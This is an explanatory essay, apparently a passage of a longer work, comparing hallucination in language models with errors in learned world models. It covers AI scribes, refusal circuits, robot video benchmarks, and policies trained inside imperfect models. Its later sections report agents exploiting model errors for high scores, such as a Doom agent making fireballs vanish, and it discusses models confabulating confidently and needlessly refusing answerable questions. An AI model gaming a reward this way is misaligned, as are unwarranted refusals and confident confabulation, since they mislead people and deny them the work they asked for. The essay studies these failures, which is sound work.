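A language model can invent facts even when it only has to report what is in a conversation or a patient's record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians checked 356 drafts from their own clinics. They found invented information in 11.5% of the drafts, and 18% left out something the physician would have included. In nine drafts, or 2.5%, the physicians judged that an invention could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The most serious errors of all kinds included an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. The drafts date from the summer of 2024, so newer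 scribes may do better. The physicians were volunteers, and each applied their own standard.

Other studies give very different rates, partly because they count different things. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a 2025 evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians labelled 1.47% of 12,999 sentences as hallucinated and considered 44% of those significant enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. A rate per sentence looks much lower than a rate per note. If false sentences fell at random, about 11% of eight-sentence notes and 26% of twenty-sentence notes would contain at least one.

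Definitions of hallucination differ too. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, a model wrote that a patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that results from liver disease. Nobody on the call had said so, but the physicians had mentioned both cirrhosis and confusion. The raters counted this as a hallucination, although many doctors would draw the same conclusion. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that such strict definitions treat ordinary clinical reasoning as fabrication. Some of the model's other errors are harder to defend, because several times it reported that a drug had been given when the physician had said only that the team was considering it or had it ready.

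Some of a language model's false statements come from errors in its input. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* tested 327 samples of nurses' speech. When the language model worked from human transcripts, 8.6% of its notes contained a hallucination. The figure was 20% with off-the-shelf speech recognition and 8% with tuned speech recognition. A transcription error can become a fluent false statement in the note, much as a faulty sensor gives a dynamics model a false starting state.

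Physicians also make mistakes, so a language model's summaries should be compared with theirs. At a Dutch hospital in April 2025, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a physician and one by a model, without knowing which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the ratings for correctness did not differ significantly. But both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a physician had written it and 85.3% when the model had.

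Newer models still invent details when the source lacks them. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on extracting information from images of Indian prescriptions. The models averaged 2.3 to 3.7 fabrications per run. Most of the fabrications about medicines were in one field, the drug's generic name, which the models have to supply from memory because the prescriptions never print it.

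### Why a model answers when it could decline

A base model has little reason to decline to answer a question, because its task is to continue the text. *Why do LLMs hallucinate*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of asking who will be president of Russia in 2080. The model has enough information to infer that 2080 is too far in the future for anyone to know the answer, but in written text, a question that calls for a name is usually followed by one.

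Training as an assistant changes this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers looked for the causes of hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying features, patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a concept. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they found that the model refuses by default and that features for known people and things suppress the refusal.

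For an unknown schoolteacher, those features should stay inactive, and the model should reply that it doesn't know the birthday. But if the teacher shares a name with a famous footballer, the familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model produces a date although it never learned the right one. On this account, the mechanism fails because the model can recognise a name without having learned the particular fact.

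Experiments on other models support a causal role for these features. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found internal directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or other entity. Changing the activity along these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The directions they found in a base model also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that training the model as an assistant repurposed an existing mechanism.

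The account also predicts that models will confabulate more about obscure but real subjects than about invented ones, because the real names are more likely to seem familiar. *HalluHard* (2026) compared the two with identically worded questions about the arts and research. Models did poorly on questions about the obscure subjects and were more likely to decline questions about the invented ones.

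Language models do not reliably decline to answer questions about invented subjects. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models asked what a non-existent concept meant made up a meaning 33.4% of the time, but when asked whether the concept existed, they were wrong only 16.2% of the time. Some models could therefore correctly say that a concept did not exist, but did not use that information when a question presupposed that it did.

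Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this gap in ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of a refusal, such as "Unsure". In 97.6% of cases, the model then gave the type of response with the higher score.

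The gap between the two scores correctly ranked an answerable question against an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, averaged over models and tests. But the score for answering was still higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers then traced the scores to individual components of each network. The components that favour answering were concentrated in the earlier layers, and the push towards an answer built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers. Components that favour declining acted mostly after that and were often too weak to reverse it. Amplifying them up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from about 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32% to about 42%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate the false answers.

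Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate network to predict from these components whether a model should answer. It was right 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models' own scores, and it cut needless refusals from 32% to 13%. The models therefore contained useful information that they did not fully use when choosing whether to answer.

These results complicate the familiar-name account. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default and familiarity suppresses the refusal, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' models initially tend toward answering, and refusal comes as a late correction. Both findings may be right, since the models and questions were different. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most false birthdays. The experiments used small models and an older Claude, so they don't show that Gemini 4 or Claude Fable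 5.1 works in either way.

### When a model's own errors are in its input

During a rollout, a dynamics model predicts from its own earlier predictions, including their errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens to language models. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

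All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns.

The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. This score excludes errors carried over from earlier turns, but it too fell as the conversation went on.

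To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from any effect of having more text in the conversation, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's previous answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. With no errors in the history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for larger models. The researchers suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum becomes more likely.

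Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that the training rewarded success at the task rather than plausible continuation and that the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and telling them to check their answers helped only partly. Deleting the earlier turns from their input reduced it.

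Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers when it had to answer directly, while GPT-5, with reasoning, could add 2,176. Both models generate text one token at a time, so this result counts against LeCun's view that errors over long outputs are "not fixable" without a major redesign. However, the task was simple arithmetic. Longer reasoning also does not reliably make a model admit ignorance, since *HalluHard* found that the effect of reasoning on abstention depended on the model.

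This is the closest experimental counterpart to compounding error, but only a partial one. In the rollout bound, a wrong total behaves like an error in the ball's position, which persists without growing. Sinha and colleagues also found that new errors become more likely after earlier ones. A dynamics model's one-step error can also rise during a rollout, but typically because the predicted states are unlike its training data, whereas the language model seems to continue a pattern of mistakes.

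A language model also has more ways to recover from an error than the simple dynamics model *f*, which has no record of earlier states to return to. In the adding task, the word list and every earlier word remained in the language model's input, so it could in principle have started again from zero. Language models can also look something up or retract an earlier statement.

### How confabulations show

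Confabulations are most common where the training data contain little about a fact, as the theorem of Kalai and colleagues predicts. They also tend to be worded confidently. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%. It therefore answered the other 27% incorrectly, about twice as often as it expressed uncertainty.

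Repeating a question exposes many confabulations, but not errors that the model has learned as if they were facts. The forum post on Gemma 2 2B describes a model confidently placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when answering in Arabic. A strongly preferred wrong answer like this is likely to recur on every attempt.

Comparing repeated answers also worked poorly on Nguyen and colleagues' unanswerable questions. They tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. Its average score for separating answerable from unanswerable questions was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. If a question rests on a false premise, a model may accept the premise every time and give similar answers.

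A reader can usually check a false statement at once against a reference work, a recording or the patient's record, but may not do so. Of the drafts that had editing data, the Davis physicians left 15% unchanged, either because they found no errors or because they did not look closely. Omissions are harder to notice because there is no false sentence to check.

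## Predicted futures compared with what happened, in simulators and on robots

Researchers can check a dynamics model by giving it the starting state and actions from a simulation or a recorded robot session, then comparing its rollout with what happened at each step. These experiments measure the size of the errors and help explain their causes.

### When errors grow and when they level off

According to the rollout bound, old errors fade in systems that damp disturbances and grow in systems that amplify them. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested whether the errors of trained networks follow this pattern. They simulated a system whose state is three numbers. The system is stable when a setting, ρ, is below 1 and unstable when ρ is above 1. For each value of ρ, they trained networks on 100 recorded trajectories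 and compared the networks' rollouts with 100 new trajectories.

In clearly stable systems, the error rose briefly, then settled at a constant level. It became much larger as ρ approached 1. When ρ was above 1, the error diverged so fast that the researchers could not usefully compute or plot it.

Other likely causes mattered less. Random disturbances raised the level of the error but did not make it grow faster. Enlarging the state from 3 numbers to 81 made little difference when the researchers kept the dynamics comparable. The choice of network had some effect, but the best type differed between a simulated balancing pole, a robot arm and a small drone.

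The errors usually levelled off after the predictions had become too poor to use for control. Lambert and colleagues also included a "model" that predicts zero at every step. Its long-range errors were often comparable to those of the trained networks, although it would be useless for control because its output never depends on the action. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a model can guide a robot.

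### Three ways a video world model goes wrong

The networks in that study predicted short lists of numbers, while many newer world models predict images. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained an image-predicting world model on data they collected themselves, so they knew exactly what the data covered.

Hansen and Wang's dataset contains 427 hours of video, in 65,600 trajectories, from 210 simulated tasks that include walking robots, robot arms, mazes and Atari games. Every frame comes with the action taken and the reward received. The behaviour ranges from expert play to random actions and people experimenting with a keyboard, because recordings of experts alone rarely show what happens after a bad move. Hansen and Wang used 200 tasks for training and kept the other ten to test performance on unfamiliar tasks. Since they had the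 simulator for every task, they could check what would have followed any action.

The model has 350 million parameters and follows the design of an earlier system called Dreamer 4. Like RoboJEPA, it turns frames into grids of numbers with an encoder, predicts the next grid with a dynamics network, and can turn grids back into pictures with a decoder. But its dynamics network starts from random noise and refines it over several steps, so two runs with the same input can predict different futures.

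Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for any output that looks plausible but departs from reality, and they trace three kinds to different parts of the model.

The first kind of error occurs when the model encodes the scene incorrectly, before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the encoder and decoder can reconstruct the player and the goal in the right places but replace the walls with those of a maze from the training data. Every later prediction then starts from the wrong maze, and even a perfect dynamics network could not correct the error.

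In the second kind, the prediction barely depends on the action. The video looks reasonable, but it shows a typical future instead of the result of the particular action. Hansen and Wang test for this by swapping actions between examples. If the model has learned what actions do, its error should rise sharply when it receives the wrong ones. They consider the model to be ignoring actions if its error rises by less than a tenth.

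The third kind is an impossible event during a rollout, such as the ball in Pong leaving the screen and then reappearing in play. Hansen and Wang distinguish this from the gradual buildup of small errors, and find it most often in states that are rare in the training data.

### Warning signals from inside the model

Each failure suggests a way to detect it without knowing the true outcome. To catch images that the model cannot represent properly, Hansen and Wang decode a predicted grid into a picture, encode that picture again, and measure how far the result is from the original grid. The distance tends to be larger when the picture contains an invented object or a corrupted layout.

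Another signal measures how much the model's estimate of the next frame changes while the model refines the noise. If the context and the action determine the outcome, the estimate should settle quickly. The remaining signal measures how much the results disagree when the model runs the same prediction from several random starting points. This is the counterpart of asking a language model the same question several times.

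Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals even when the prediction is good, so Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of movement in the scene. They then compared the adjusted signals with the rollout error in about 9,000 test sequences of 24 frames. Each signal's rank correlation with the error was about 0.80 in absolute value, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the signal ranks the sequences exactly by error.

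The signals were also usually higher on tasks where the model failed. A signal was higher for a task where the model ignored actions than for one without that failure 87% to 89% of the time. For tasks with a diverging rollout, the figure was 92% to 94%, compared with the 50% expected by chance in both cases.

Part of that success may come from how Hansen and Wang measured failure. They compared each rollout with a repeat of the last real frame, and called the rollout divergent if it was no more accurate. When almost nothing moves, repeating the last frame is already accurate. The amount of movement alone identified divergent tasks 93% of the time, as often as the signals did. Dividing a signal by movement also raises it in still scenes, where rollouts are most likely to be called divergent. The signals were clearly better than movement at identifying ignored actions, where movement reached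 only 80%.

### Whether missing data explain the errors

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is "inherently a data coverage issue". Their best evidence comes from comparing the ten unfamiliar tasks with ten familiar ones. The encoder and decoder reproduced frames with an accuracy of 38.3 decibels (dB) on the familiar tasks and 17.3 dB on the unfamiliar ones. A drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error, so the squared error was more than a hundred times as large on the unfamiliar tasks. Rollouts were 3.0 dB better than repeating the last frame on the familiar tasks, but 12.4 dB worse on the unfamiliar ones.

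A small amount of new data fixed most of this. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task, choosing actions with a high round-trip signal, and trained the model further on them. Reconstruction on the unfamiliar tasks rose to 36.1 dB, and rollouts became 3.0 dB better than repeating the last frame. Data from people playing freely gave better results, 37.1 and 3.9 dB. When the researchers retrained only the dynamics network on random play, leaving the encoder and decoder unchanged, rollouts remained 11.3 dB worse than repeating the last frame. This means that misread scenes accounted for most of the error on new tasks.

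The benefit for planning was much smaller. Hansen and Wang had the model choose actions by comparing predicted futures, and scored the results from 0 to 1. Random actions scored 0.12 on the unfamiliar tasks. The model scored 0.28 before training on any data from them, 0.33 after training on the 50 targeted trajectories, and 0.36 with human or expert data. Training on random play lowered its score to 0.23, even though its predicted images improved greatly. These scores average only three attempts per task. The search for actions also starts from a policy that imitates the training data, so some of the differences may come from that policy rather than the predictions.

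Planning was also weak on the familiar tasks. The model scored 0.26 on them before the extra training, and the best score with any new data was 0.38. A lack of data from those tasks cannot be the whole reason, since the model had trained on 260 episodes of each.

The amount of training data is also a poor guide to where the model fails. The number of training frames for a task identified ignored actions 60% of the time and divergent rollouts 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The coverage explanation could still be right, because a thousand frames may cover a swinging pendulum thoroughly but an Atari game hardly at all. Distance from the nearest training examples, which measures coverage more directly, identified ignored actions 81% of the time and divergent rollouts 73% of the time. The model's own warning signals were still more accurate.

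Other experiments point to causes of error besides data coverage. Lambert and colleagues gave every system the same number of training trajectories, and the errors still depended mainly on how stable the system was. They also found that one-step error did not increase later in their simulated trajectories, where the data were sparser.

The design of the model can determine whether it ignores actions. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplied robot actions to the same video model in different ways and scored how closely the predicted arm followed the real arm's path. With no actions, the score was 0.158. Feeding the actions in through cross-attention, a common method for conditioning video on text, raised it only to 0.162. Drawing the planned movements as a map aligned with the video's pixels raised it to 0.353. More recordings might have helped the weaker design, but this improvement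 came from changing how the actions entered the network.

The coverage explanation therefore fits misread scenes well but only partly accounts for ignored actions. In unstable systems, even a small error in a well-covered region can ruin a long prediction. Hansen and Wang note that their results come from one fairly small model in simulators, and that much larger models or real robots with noisy sensors may behave differently.

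### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Good coverage would matter less if a model learned the law behind its data, since the law also applies to cases missing from the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The network received only positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

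Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses, divided by the square of the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force. They reasoned that it should need only a few examples if it already used Newton's law internally. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

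They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. For one sample of systems, the best formula was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which does not depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them close to Newton's. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, speeds and relative positions, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

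This result is compatible with accurate orbit predictions. Astronomers predicted orbits from Kepler's ellipses before Newton explained them, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on each other, so geometry was enough for the task. Some other questions about the same system, such as how a rocket's thrust would change an orbit, require knowing the force. Near-perfect accuracy on recorded orbits gives no assurance that the model would answer them correctly.

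Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves and then trained them further to output the board. The predicted board was often wrong in places, but it frequently had the same legal next moves as the true board. The networks seemed to have kept enough of the board to predict the next move and lost the rest. This qualifies Dubois's argument from OthelloGPT, because a network can contain information without using it on a new task.

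In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simple simulated scenes of shapes that move and collide according to classical mechanics. The models were almost perfect on scenes within the range of the training data but failed outside it, where they tended to imitate the closest training example. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, speed and shape, although colour doesn't affect how an object moves.

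Adding more varied footage of the physical world did not fix this in one test. Ma and colleagues added internet and physics videos to the robot recordings used to train one of their models, and report that its average score on seven measures rose from 0.565 to 0.614. The gain came entirely from one measure, which gives higher scores for stable textures and which they found to be misleading. The average of the other six fell slightly, and the predicted arm followed its true path no better than before.

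### Replaying a robot's recorded actions

The most direct test on real machines is *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026). This benchmark gave seven models the first camera frame of a recorded session and the exact sequence of movements that followed. The models then had to generate the rest of the video without being given another real frame.

The benchmark contains 335 recordings of two types of robot and of human hands. The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water and opening drawers. Each recording of a human-operated episode lasts about two minutes and includes several attempts, about 40% of which fail. These failures are essential because if every recorded attempt succeeded, a model could score well by always showing success, whatever the robot did.

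In one example, a real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and misses it. Given the same movements, the model generates a video in which the gripper picks the fruit up. The arm and fruit both look right, so a viewer who hadn't seen the real recording would have little reason to doubt the video.

A plausible cause is the mix of training data. Only about 20% of the attempts that Duan and colleagues recorded to train models for one of the robots were failed or clumsy. When a gripper closes near a fruit in those recordings, the fruit usually ends up in the gripper. A model that has learned this pattern, but not the exact geometry of contact, will tend to predict a successful grasp, much as a language model gives a date when asked about a birthday.

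Duan and colleagues illustrate this bias but do not score failed attempts separately, so it is unclear how common it is. Models also make the opposite mistake. In another example, the real robot closes every drawer, but the model predicts that one stays open.

To score outcomes, GPT-5.5 wrote short statements about the real scene at the end of each attempt, such as which container a fruit was in, and checked them against the predicted frame. Two other measures compare the positions of arms and objects, and the appearance of the areas where they touch. The overall score is the average of the three. In a separate study with 119 people, the measures matched people's preferences between pairs of videos about nine times in ten.

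The table gives the results for one of the robots, the AgiBot G2, out of 100.

| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full episode | Outcomes, first 30 seconds | Outcomes, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |

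Cosmos 3 has the second-highest overall score over 30 seconds but the lowest over the full episode, so a 30-second test would not have predicted its full-episode ranking. The decline is also larger than the full-episode scores show, because those scores include the first 30 seconds. If the full-episode score is an even average over time, Cosmos 3 scored about 17 on the rest of the episode, compared with about 60 for GE-Sim 2.0.

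GE-Sim 2.0 receives its actions as maps aligned with the image, like the best design in Ma and colleagues' test, and it keeps several earlier frames in memory. Either feature might explain its lead, as might its earlier training on a closely related robot, the AgiBot G1. On YAM, a robot less like the G1, GE-Sim 2.0's overall lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds was 7 points, compared with about 20 on the robot closely related to the G1.

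The outcome scores probably make the models look more accurate than they are. GPT-5.5 wrote a statement for every object whose position it could judge, including objects that the robot never touched, so a model gets credit for showing an untouched banana in the same place. This may be why one model of human hands scored 55 for outcomes in the first 30 seconds and 56 over the full episode, while its score for the positions of hands and objects fell from 57 to 24.

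All the models predicted arms better than objects. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for arm position and 45 for object position, and IRASim scored 79 and 29. This is unsurprising, because the recorded actions largely determine where the arm goes, whereas the object's path depends on contact, weight and friction. The object usually matters more for planning, and a convincing arm can make the whole prediction seem right when the object is wrong.

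### Which measures predict usefulness

The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that a prediction can look accurate but be physically wrong, or be physically plausible but not help in choosing an action. To improve their models, developers therefore need to know which measurements track usefulness.

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark called WMBench, in which they ran robot policies inside models that more than 100 teams had submitted to a public competition. The policy chose an action, the model generated the next stretch of video, and the policy responded to that video. Each episode consisted of 20 to 30 such stretches. Human raters then compared each episode with the real robot's attempt. They gave 3 points for the right outcome in a convincing video, 2 for the right outcome in a flawed one, 1 for the wrong outcome in a convincing video, and 0 for the wrong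 outcome in a flawed one.

The researchers then compared these ratings with automatic measures. The best predictor was whether objects kept their identity from frame to frame, with a correlation of 0.88 across submissions. The correlation for correct perspective and lighting was 0.86. The ratings had almost no correlation, at 0.11, with whether a written description of the predicted video matched one of the real video.

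Some popular measures correlated negatively with the human ratings (−0.45 for background stability and −0.42 for texture stability). This is because a frozen video is perfectly stable, so it scores well although nothing in it responds to the robot. This happened even though both measures included a penalty for lack of movement. The same problem arises with the "model" in Lambert and colleagues' study that always predicts zero.

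Ma and colleagues conclude that faithfulness to actions over long rollouts matters more than visual realism. Their correlations do not clearly show this, since the visual quality measures, as a group, best predicted the ratings. But the raters were partly scoring visual quality, which would produce some of that correlation. Rating the outcome alone would have tested the conclusion better.

The long rollouts support this more firmly. Over 40 seconds, several general video models began with plausible footage but then failed to keep the camera position or the identity of objects consistent. The accuracy of one, SVD, fell from 14.1 dB in the first eight seconds to 6.9 dB in the last eight. Adding a memory that always keeps the first frame made another model more accurate throughout, with an increase from 13.4 to 17.4 dB in the last eight seconds. The memory adds no new observation, but it keeps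 the model from relying only on its own recent output.

*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) tests whether a robot can complete tasks using movements from generated videos. A model generates a video of a robot doing a task, a second network infers the actions that would produce those movements, and a real robot carries them out. The success rate was about 0% for most models, while WoW reached 41%. The second network can also make mistakes, so some failures may come from it rather than the video model.

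World models have done better at comparing policies. *WorldEval* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how policies perform in its model and on real robots. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation* describes a similar test of the company's own model. People judging the generated videos correctly identified the best and worst of eight policies, but ranked some similar policies in the middle slightly out of order. On a smaller set, the correlation with real performance was 0.986.

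Runway tested only whether the model ranks policies correctly, not whether it predicts how often each one succeeds. A model can get the ranking right and still overestimate the success rates. If its only error is to predict success for half of all real failures, policies that succeed 60% and 40% of the time will appear to succeed 80% and 70% of the time. A developer could still pick the better policy, but anyone relying on the 80% figure to decide whether the robot is ready for a factory would expect half as many failures as actually occur. *WorldEval* also proposes using its model to screen out dangerous actions. That requires predicting individual failures, and a model biased towards success would miss some of them.

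The policies in these rankings were also not trained to do well inside the model. A policy trained that way can exploit the model's errors, which makes it a harder test of the model.

### Which errors resemble confabulation

The misread maze is the error most like a language model's false birthday. The model has no record of the right walls, so it supplies familiar ones, and the result is as sharp and orderly as a correct picture. But repeating the prediction would not expose the error, because the encoder does not sample at random. The round-trip test is one alternative way to check for it.

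The false prediction that a missed grasp succeeds is also plausible and reflects what usually happened in the training data, but it may not be arbitrary. If nearly every recorded grasp succeeds, most random starting points will lead to the same false success. The error would then resemble that of the language model that confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai more than that of the one that gives a different birthday each time. Duan and colleagues did not test whether the false success changes from run to run.

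Errors like the reappearing ball in Pong resemble confabulations in that disagreement between random starting points was a good warning of divergent rollouts. But unlike a false date, the reappearing ball looks wrong to an attentive viewer.

When the model of the ball on the table drifts, the predicted position becomes increasingly wrong, but a viewer sees nothing identifiable as invented. An engineer can use past recordings to measure how the error grows and stop the rollout before it becomes too large. A reader cannot choose a similar cutoff for a chatbot's answer, because a false date may come in the first sentence as easily as in the last.

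When a model ignores the action, the fault is hardest to recognise from a single prediction, which may even be correct if the action was typical. The fault appears only when someone changes the action and the predicted future stays the same. This defeats the model's purpose in planning, which is to compare actions. If a planner gets almost identical futures for a gentle push and a hard one, it will choose between them based on the small differences that remain, which may have nothing to do with the real ball.

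## Experiments in which a policy is trained inside the model

Developers train robot policies inside learned models because real trials are slow and can damage the robot. The replay tests of Duan and colleagues used recorded actions, but a policy learning inside a model chooses its own actions, which determine which predictions matter. Because training searches for high scores, it tends to find prediction errors that raise the score.

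### How a search finds the model's mistakes

The usual method is reinforcement learning. A program runs a policy in the model many times with small variations, adds up the predicted reward of each run, and adjusts the policy toward the variations that scored best. It may repeat this cycle thousands of times.

Suppose the program in the earlier example can earn up to 10 points for making the ball stop near the edge of the table, and can choose among 1,000 pushes. The model predicts the correct score for 999 of them, the best of which earns 8 points. The remaining push is so hard that it knocks the real ball onto the floor for 0 points, but the model predicts 10. The model's average error over all the pushes is 0.01 points, but the program chooses the hard push because it has the highest predicted score, and the error in that prediction is 10 points.

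Tests on recorded data can't reveal the error if the data include no push that hard. More training inside the model doesn't help, because every repetition produces the same false score. Underrating a push does less harm, because the program then avoids it and at worst misses a good option. Even if a model's errors cancel out on average, the search is likely to select a policy that the model overrates.

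The risk grows during training, because each adjustment can take the policy further from the recorded behaviour. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained a model on data from one policy and then kept improving the policy without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the policy's behaviour diverged from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that almost every imperfect model ranks some policies in the wrong order, but only experiments can show how much this worsens the policy that a search finds.

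### An agent that survived only in the imagined game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on a scenario from the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

The researchers first recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The second network gives probabilities for several possible futures. The software samples one of them, and a temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to play entirely inside the model.

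| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the trained agent was almost perfect in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which survived for 210 steps. With so little randomness, the model never generated a future in which the monsters fired, so the agent had nothing to dodge. In early experiments, the agent also found a way of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed. It could read the model's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

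Raising the temperature made the model harder to play in and the tricks less reliable. The most nearly deterministic version of the model was also the most misleading, which is relevant to Nabla's promise of deterministic decisions. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that an agent can easily exploit an imperfect deterministic model. But adding randomness only partly solves the problem. The researchers could not tell from scores inside the model that 1.15 was the best temperature, so they had to play the real game. Even at that temperature, the agent's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 steps.

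### Short rollouts and penalties for uncertainty

Janner and colleagues limited the policy's exploitation of model errors by keeping rollouts short. Their program starts from a state recorded in the real environment, runs the model for a few steps, and trains the policy on the result. The policy then acts in the real environment, which was a physics simulator in their experiments, and the program trains the model on the new data. Short rollouts give errors less time to grow, and the new data correct the model in the situations the policy now reaches.

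On a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training gave the best results. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The rewards that the model predicted for a trained Hopper policy closely matched those in the simulator. Across the other tasks the model tended to underestimate rewards, whereas a policy exploiting the model's errors would lead to overestimates.

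Training a policy inside a learned model requires a steady supply of real data. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once developers trust the model, they often use 5 to 20 predicted steps for every real one, but they still need the real steps to correct the model's bias. In fields such as medicine, developers may have only past recordings, so no new data corrects the model once training starts.

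For that situation, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = *r* − λ*u*,

where *r* is the predicted reward, *u* is the estimated uncertainty of the prediction, and λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. To obtain *u*, they train several networks on the same recordings. Each network predicts the next state and how widely the true state might vary around that prediction, and *u* is the largest of these estimated spreads.

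In the example of the 1,000 pushes, suppose *u* is 0.5 for the best safe push and 4 for the hard one. Without a penalty, the hard push scores 10 and the safe push scores 8. With λ = 1, the hard push scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the safe push scores 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the safe push wins, as it does for any λ above about 0.57. But if all the networks' predictions for the hard push are wrong with low uncertainty, so that its *u* is also 0.5, the hard push keeps its two-point lead whatever the value of λ.

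The theory behind the penalty assumes that *u* is never smaller than the model's true error. With a suitable λ, a policy's average score in reality is then at least as high as its penalised score in the model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical estimate of *u* isn't guaranteed to meet this assumption, and they leave λ for the user to choose. How closely uncertainty estimates follow actual errors has to be tested separately.

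The penalty raised the average score on 11 of the 12 sets of recordings in a benchmark of simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On the twelfth, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while a policy that only imitated the recordings scored 111.9.

The largest benefit came on a new task. The recordings showed a simulated four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, but the policy had to make it run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded attempt would have earned 2,312 points on this task. A policy trained in the model without the penalty earned 14 points, and one trained with it earned 2,531. The policy trained with the penalty couldn't have beaten the best recorded attempt by avoiding every unfamiliar situation.

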